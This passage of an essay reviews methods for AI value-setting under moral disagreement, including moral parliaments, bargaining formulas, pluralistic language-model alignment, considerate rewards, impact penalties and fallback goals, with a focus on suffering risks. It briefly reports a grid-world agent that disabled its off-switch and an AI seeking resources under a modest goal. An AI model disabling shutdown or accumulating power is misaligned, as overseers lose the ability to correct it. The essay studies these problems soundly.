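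The parliament's decisions can also be inconsistent. Suppose a third of the delegates rank three designs for a workforce in the order X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. In votes between two designs at a time, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Deciding everything in one session would remove such inconsistencies, but Newberry and Ord think this would be far too complicated to offer practical guidance.

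### Bargaining over the fast and gentle plans

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imaginary debate with a formula. For two views A and B, it selects the option that maximises

(uA − dA)^pA × (uB − dB)^pB.

On each view, u is how good the option is, d is how good the result would be without an agreement, and p is the agent's confidence in the view. An option that is worse on either view than having no agreement is ruled out. The formula is a weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in economics, and it gives the same answer whatever units each view uses.

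The fast and gentle plans from the earlier bargain between two systems can serve as a test. This time a single AI gives 60% weight to view A, on which only output matters, and 40% to view B, on which only suffering matters. The fast plan is worth 100 on view A and −10 on view B. The gentle plan is worth 98 on view A and 0 on view B, and doing nothing is worth 0 on both.

An AI that followed its favoured view would choose the fast plan. Suppose that without an agreement, a lottery gives A a 60% chance of control and B a 40% chance, and that B would do nothing. The lottery is worth 60 on view A and −6 on view B. The fast plan is ruled out because it is worth −10 on view B, which is worse than the lottery. The gentle plan scores 38^0.6 × 6^0.4, or about 18, and no other plan or mixture of plans scores higher.

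However, this result depends on what B would do if it won the lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the lottery is well defined only if each view has a single favourite option. View B has two, since doing nothing and the gentle plan both cause no suffering. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also discuss other starting points for the bargain, and the table shows what each would imply here.

| Without an agreement | Value on view A | Value on view B | What the formula selects |
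|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, and B would do nothing | 60 | −6 | Gentle plan |
| Lottery, and B would choose the gentle plan | 99.2 | −6 | Fast plan with a 60% chance, otherwise gentle |
| Each view gets its worst result from any option | 0 | −10 | Gentle plan |
| Each view gets its worst result from the two plans | 98 | −10 | Fast plan with a 60% chance, otherwise gentle |
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | No verdict, since every acceptable option scores zero |

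In the first two rows, B has influence because it might waste everything A cares about. If B would choose the gentle plan out of consideration for A, A has no reason to fear the lottery or to give up its 60% chance of the fast plan.

The principle behind the fourth row is that a clearly bad option shouldn't affect the choice among good ones. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of a grant-maker who is comparing several good proposals when somebody applies to inject rats with random chemicals. Doing nothing perhaps shouldn't affect the choice between the two plans either, because the gentle plan is far better than doing nothing on view A and no worse on view B. But without that option, the formula gives the plan with suffering workers a 60% chance.

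Maximising expected choiceworthiness is less fragile in this case. If one unit on view B counts as much as one on view A, the fast plan scores 56 and the gentle plan 58.8. The gentle plan scores higher as long as a unit on view B counts for more than 0.3 of a unit on view A. But somebody has to set that exchange rate, and people who disagree about suffering will disagree about the rate too.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of this method to their own formula. One reason is that the formula can rate a compromise and a gamble as equally good. Suppose the value of the future on each view is proportional to the number of settlements run according to that view. The formula then rates using the fast plan in 60% of settlements the same as a 60% chance of using it in all of them. But people who want to split a donation between two causes are rarely just as happy to toss a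 weighted coin to decide which cause gets the whole sum.

Another reason is that the answer depends on how many decisions the agent considers together. In the paper's example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to the homeless or to preventing extinction. She is equally confident in two moral views that disagree on both questions, but each question matters greatly on one view and only slightly on the other. If she applies the formula to each question separately, she decides each by a coin toss, which is worth 0 on average on both views. If she considers the questions together, she follows each view on the question that matters greatly on that view, which is worth 9 on both.

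An AI that bargained separately over each robot design or simulation could miss similar compromises. It would find more of them by considering all its decisions together, but nobody could list every decision involved in settling a galaxy.

The formula does have an advantage when a view with little support has enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects don't feel anything but knows there are about 10^19 of them. If she gives insect sentience a one-in-a-million chance, the expected number of sentient insects is over a thousand times the number of people. Maximising expected choiceworthiness could lead her to devote her life to insects. An AI could reason the same way about simple subroutines and devote a civilisation to them.

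The bargaining formula reduces this tendency but doesn't always prevent it. Suppose a view with 99% of the weight loses 1 unit by conceding and another 1,000 if there is no agreement. If the view with 1% loses nothing without an agreement, it prevails under the formula. This might be a good way to secure precautions that require little sacrifice for minds that probably don't suffer, but the result again depends on what happens without an agreement.

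### Pluralistic answers

Research on language models has mostly treated pluralism as a question of how to answer people who disagree. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or a substantial part of the population agrees with it.
- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully answers from whichever perspective the user or developer selects.
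- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose 70% of people would allow workers that may suffer, provided the workers made a settlement more productive, and 30% would forbid them. An Overton-pluralistic model would explain both positions. A steerable model would argue for whichever one the user selected. A distributional model would favor allowing the workers in 70% of its answers.

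These methods work better for answering questions than for deciding what to do. An AI can describe both positions in one paragraph, but it must either use the workers or not. A distributional model running 1,000 settlements would use workers that may suffer in about 700 of them. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the general problem that common opinions appear more often even when they are harmful, and suggest first restricting the model to reasonable answers. They define the reference population as a set of people, so a digital worker's interests would count only if some of those people spoke up for it.

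They also argue that standard training from human feedback assumes that a model should fit the average person's preferences. It treats differences between people as noise, which may contribute to the narrowing of values that researchers have measured in current models.

Newer work offers several ways to reverse this. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), developers can steer a model with reward models fitted to individual users, or adapt it to a group's preferences using little information. Modular Pluralism collects responses from separate models that represent different communities, then uses another model to summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to produce the range of views by itself.

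Good answers may not show which values a model is applying. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models follow an organisation's own policy when making decisions on its behalf. In one domain, models reached similarly accurate decisions even though their reasoning differed greatly in how well it followed the policy. Similarly, one AI might use workers that feel no pain because it cares about the workers, and another because they are the cheapest. Nobody could tell the two AIs apart by their choices until workers that feel pain became cheaper.

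### Counting other agents' prospects

A more direct method is to make other agents' prospects part of the AI's reward. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this for an agent that completes a task before others use the same environment. When it reaches a final state s′, its reward for that step is

α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′).

Here r is the agent's ordinary reward and γ is the discount rate. Each V is a possible description of how good the final state is for those who come afterwards, and P(V) is the probability that it is correct. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to everyone else's. If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores others.

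*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2024) illustrates the effect with Alice, who loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through her garden. An agent that doesn't care about Alice takes the short cut across her flowers. With a coefficient of 1 for Alice, it walks around them. With a coefficient of 10, the agent counts her loss as 200 points, so it spends 50 points on a fence that also keeps her neighbour Bob out.

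In another experiment, from the 2021 paper, two agents have to build a box in a factory that has only one key. They work at the same time, and the first agent's reward includes a share of the second's.

| Caring coefficient | First agent's total | Second agent's total | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
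| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the second agent go first |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so a coefficient just above 1/90 is enough. Similarly, an AI with view A's goal would switch from the fast plan to the gentle one if it gave view B a coefficient above 0.2, since it would give up 2 units to prevent a loss of 10. It would do so even if it had no rivals and nobody could offer it anything in return.

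The method needs changes before it could apply to a system that settles galaxies. In the garden version, the agent counts its effect on others only when it finishes, so it may have a reason never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if, among other conditions, every step reduces the agent's own reward. But a paperclip maximiser gains from every step and has no natural end point. The version in the key experiment is more suitable because it counts other agents' rewards as they occur.

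The agent can combine other agents' prospects by taking the average, considering only the worst case, or counting losses compared with the starting state while ignoring gains. If nonexistence counts as zero, the last rule penalises creating miserable workers but gives no credit for creating happy ones. A classical utilitarian would object to this, while many people with suffering-focused views would approve.

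Another version rewards the agent for preserving options, meaning tasks that others may want to start later. This could protect a worker's ability to leave its job if the designer listed leaving as an option. But a mind can have many options and still be in agony, so rewarding options doesn't replace accounting for how the mind feels.

Alamdari and colleagues do not explain how to get a realistic estimate of what others value, and they note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. The problem is worse for minds the AI has yet to design, such as workers, because it could give them preferences that make almost any treatment look acceptable.

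Attainable utility preservation uses less information about others. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise an agent for changing its own ability to achieve other goals. For action a in state s, the reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the ordinary reward, Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i after an action, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An action that doubled the agent's ability to achieve every auxiliary goal would reduce its reward by λ. The penalty therefore discourages sudden gains in power as well as damage.

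Turner and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where the side effects included pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person. The auxiliary goals were random, but as few as five were enough to make the agent careful. One version still disabled its off-switch. Its penalty measured effects only one step ahead, and shutdown came later, so disabling the switch added little to the penalty. Turner and colleagues propose comparing longer sequences of actions to correct this.

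The penalty could reduce suffering risks because an agent with less power has fewer opportunities to cause harm. But it doesn't measure suffering, so the agent incurs the same penalty for a workforce that suffers as for one that doesn't, if both leave it equally able to pursue every auxiliary goal.

### Preparing for failure

Any of these methods could fail, and some failures would be worse than others. Gloor suggests comparing ways to specify an AI's values by how bad the result would be if each failed, and working on the one least likely to lead to disaster. Sotala and Gloor add that people with different values should look for measures that reduce suffering risks without making extinction more likely, since everyone could support those.

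Gloor proposes giving an AI a backup goal, a simpler and less ambitious goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. The difficulty is choosing tests that people with different values can accept, and making sure the backup goal takes over only when it should.

Suppose 10% of main goals are near misses that would cause vast suffering and the rest are good. A test that catches 90% of near misses and wrongly rejects 5% of good goals reduces the risk of a near miss from 10% to 1%, but loses a good future in 4.5% of cases. Most people would probably accept that. A stricter test that catches 99% of near misses but rejects half the good goals reduces the risk by only another 0.9 percentage points, and loses a good future in another 40.5% of cases. If the fallback leads to an empty world, the stricter test is worthwhile only for someone who thinks a near miss is more than 45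 times as bad as a good future is good.

Even a modest-sounding fallback goal, such as "keep this object safe", could lead the AI to seek as many resources as a paperclip protector would. A better fallback would be a task that the AI can finish, followed by shutdown.

Fallback goals are most practical for teams that already worry about safety. For other projects, Gloor suggests using "dummy goals" in early experiments. A dummy goal should be easy to program and interesting enough for researchers to measure progress, and it should lead to a tolerable outcome if the system unexpectedly becomes superintelligent. The hard part is persuading teams to use one when they don't expect their system to become superintelligent.

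Yudkowsky has proposed keeping an AI's design far from any design that could aim at the worst outcomes. For example, an AI that maximised everyone's welfare would need a detailed description of what people most want to avoid, and an error that reversed its goal could lead it to produce torment. An AI that designs solar panels doesn't need that description, and the same error would lead it to produce bad solar panels.

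This conflicts with the methods that count other agents' interests, because those methods require the AI to know what others value. Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could set a caring coefficient so that the agent harms others instead of helping them. With a coefficient of −10 for Alice, the agent would gain 200 points by trampling her flowers.

A designer could reduce the conflict with cruder protections. A rule against creating digital minds requires less knowledge of suffering than a goal of making every mind happy, and an AI that reversed the rule would create minds but have no particular reason to torment them. (A surrogate goal serves a related purpose by directing threats at something harmless.) But the AI would still need a way to recognise minds, and crude rules would miss unfamiliar ones. The separation seems most useful for systems with narrow tasks, because a system that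 governs everybody would have to know a good deal about what hurts them.

### Who gets a seat?

Most of these methods start from the values of people who can express them. Hens, simulated animals and simple subroutines are represented only by humans or moral views that count their interests. In a moral parliament, a view that subroutines matter, held with 1% confidence, would get one delegate in a hundred, even if subroutines made up nearly all the minds in the universe.

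Developers can represent the interests of such beings in written principles. For example, a line about harm to animals may have improved Claude's score on an animal-welfare test. Principles are easy to read and revise, but the developer has to think of which beings to include. A model that follows a line about animals might not apply it to distressed software.

Digital minds could eventually speak for themselves, but that would create other difficulties. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) observes that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate their production or change the rule of one person, one vote.

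Consent is also unreliable. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not be made to work without it. But a designer could build a mind that always agrees, and an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited workforce. They therefore recommend against creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created. To enforce such rules, a digital mind could inspect private computers, report any crimes and then erase its memory of everything else.

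Another suggestion is to create minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of existing minds. This would make agreement easier, but a careless designer could follow the suggestion by making workers that never object. This approach is safe only when combined with the rule against creating miserable minds.

### Cruel values and permanent bargains

If every value system gets some weight, so do those that endorse cruelty. Suppose one in a hundred delegates in a moral parliament holds that sinners deserve torment, and the others count that torment as a loss of 10,000 units. If the others believe that a lottery will decide, they see a 1% chance of torment, which is an expected loss of 100 units, and would concede nearly that much to change the delegate's vote. The delegate would extort these concessions even though torment would never win the actual vote.

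The obvious remedy is to exclude certain options before the bargaining starts. Sorensen and colleagues similarly say that developers may rule out some answers for safety and refuse to steer a model towards hateful views, though they admit that such choices can be subjective or arbitrary. A designer who bans torture is imposing a value on people who disagree. But respecting other value systems doesn't require allowing torture, and the victims would have the strongest objection to it.

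Cruelty is harder to exclude when people don't recognise it as cruelty. A fair bargain among today's humans might protect factory farming. An AI that permanently enforced that bargain would preserve the error while respecting the values of everyone who agreed to it.

An AI could avoid this by changing the weight it gives each view as it learned more. If new evidence raised its confidence from 1% to 40% that subroutines suffer, their delegates would increase from one to forty. But this works only if the AI keeps the question open. A single agreement about the entire future would settle it using the evidence available on the first day. Newberry and Ord leave open when a moral parliament should repeal its earlier decisions.

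Allowing revisions also has a drawback, because a group that gives up half its galaxies in return for workers that don't feel pain needs to know that the others won't reopen the deal once they have the galaxies. The parties could compromise by fixing the protections against severe suffering and the division of territory, but letting the list of protected minds grow. They would still have to agree in advance on what evidence would add a new kind of mind to the list, and those who expected to give something up to protect it would have a reason to set the standard high.
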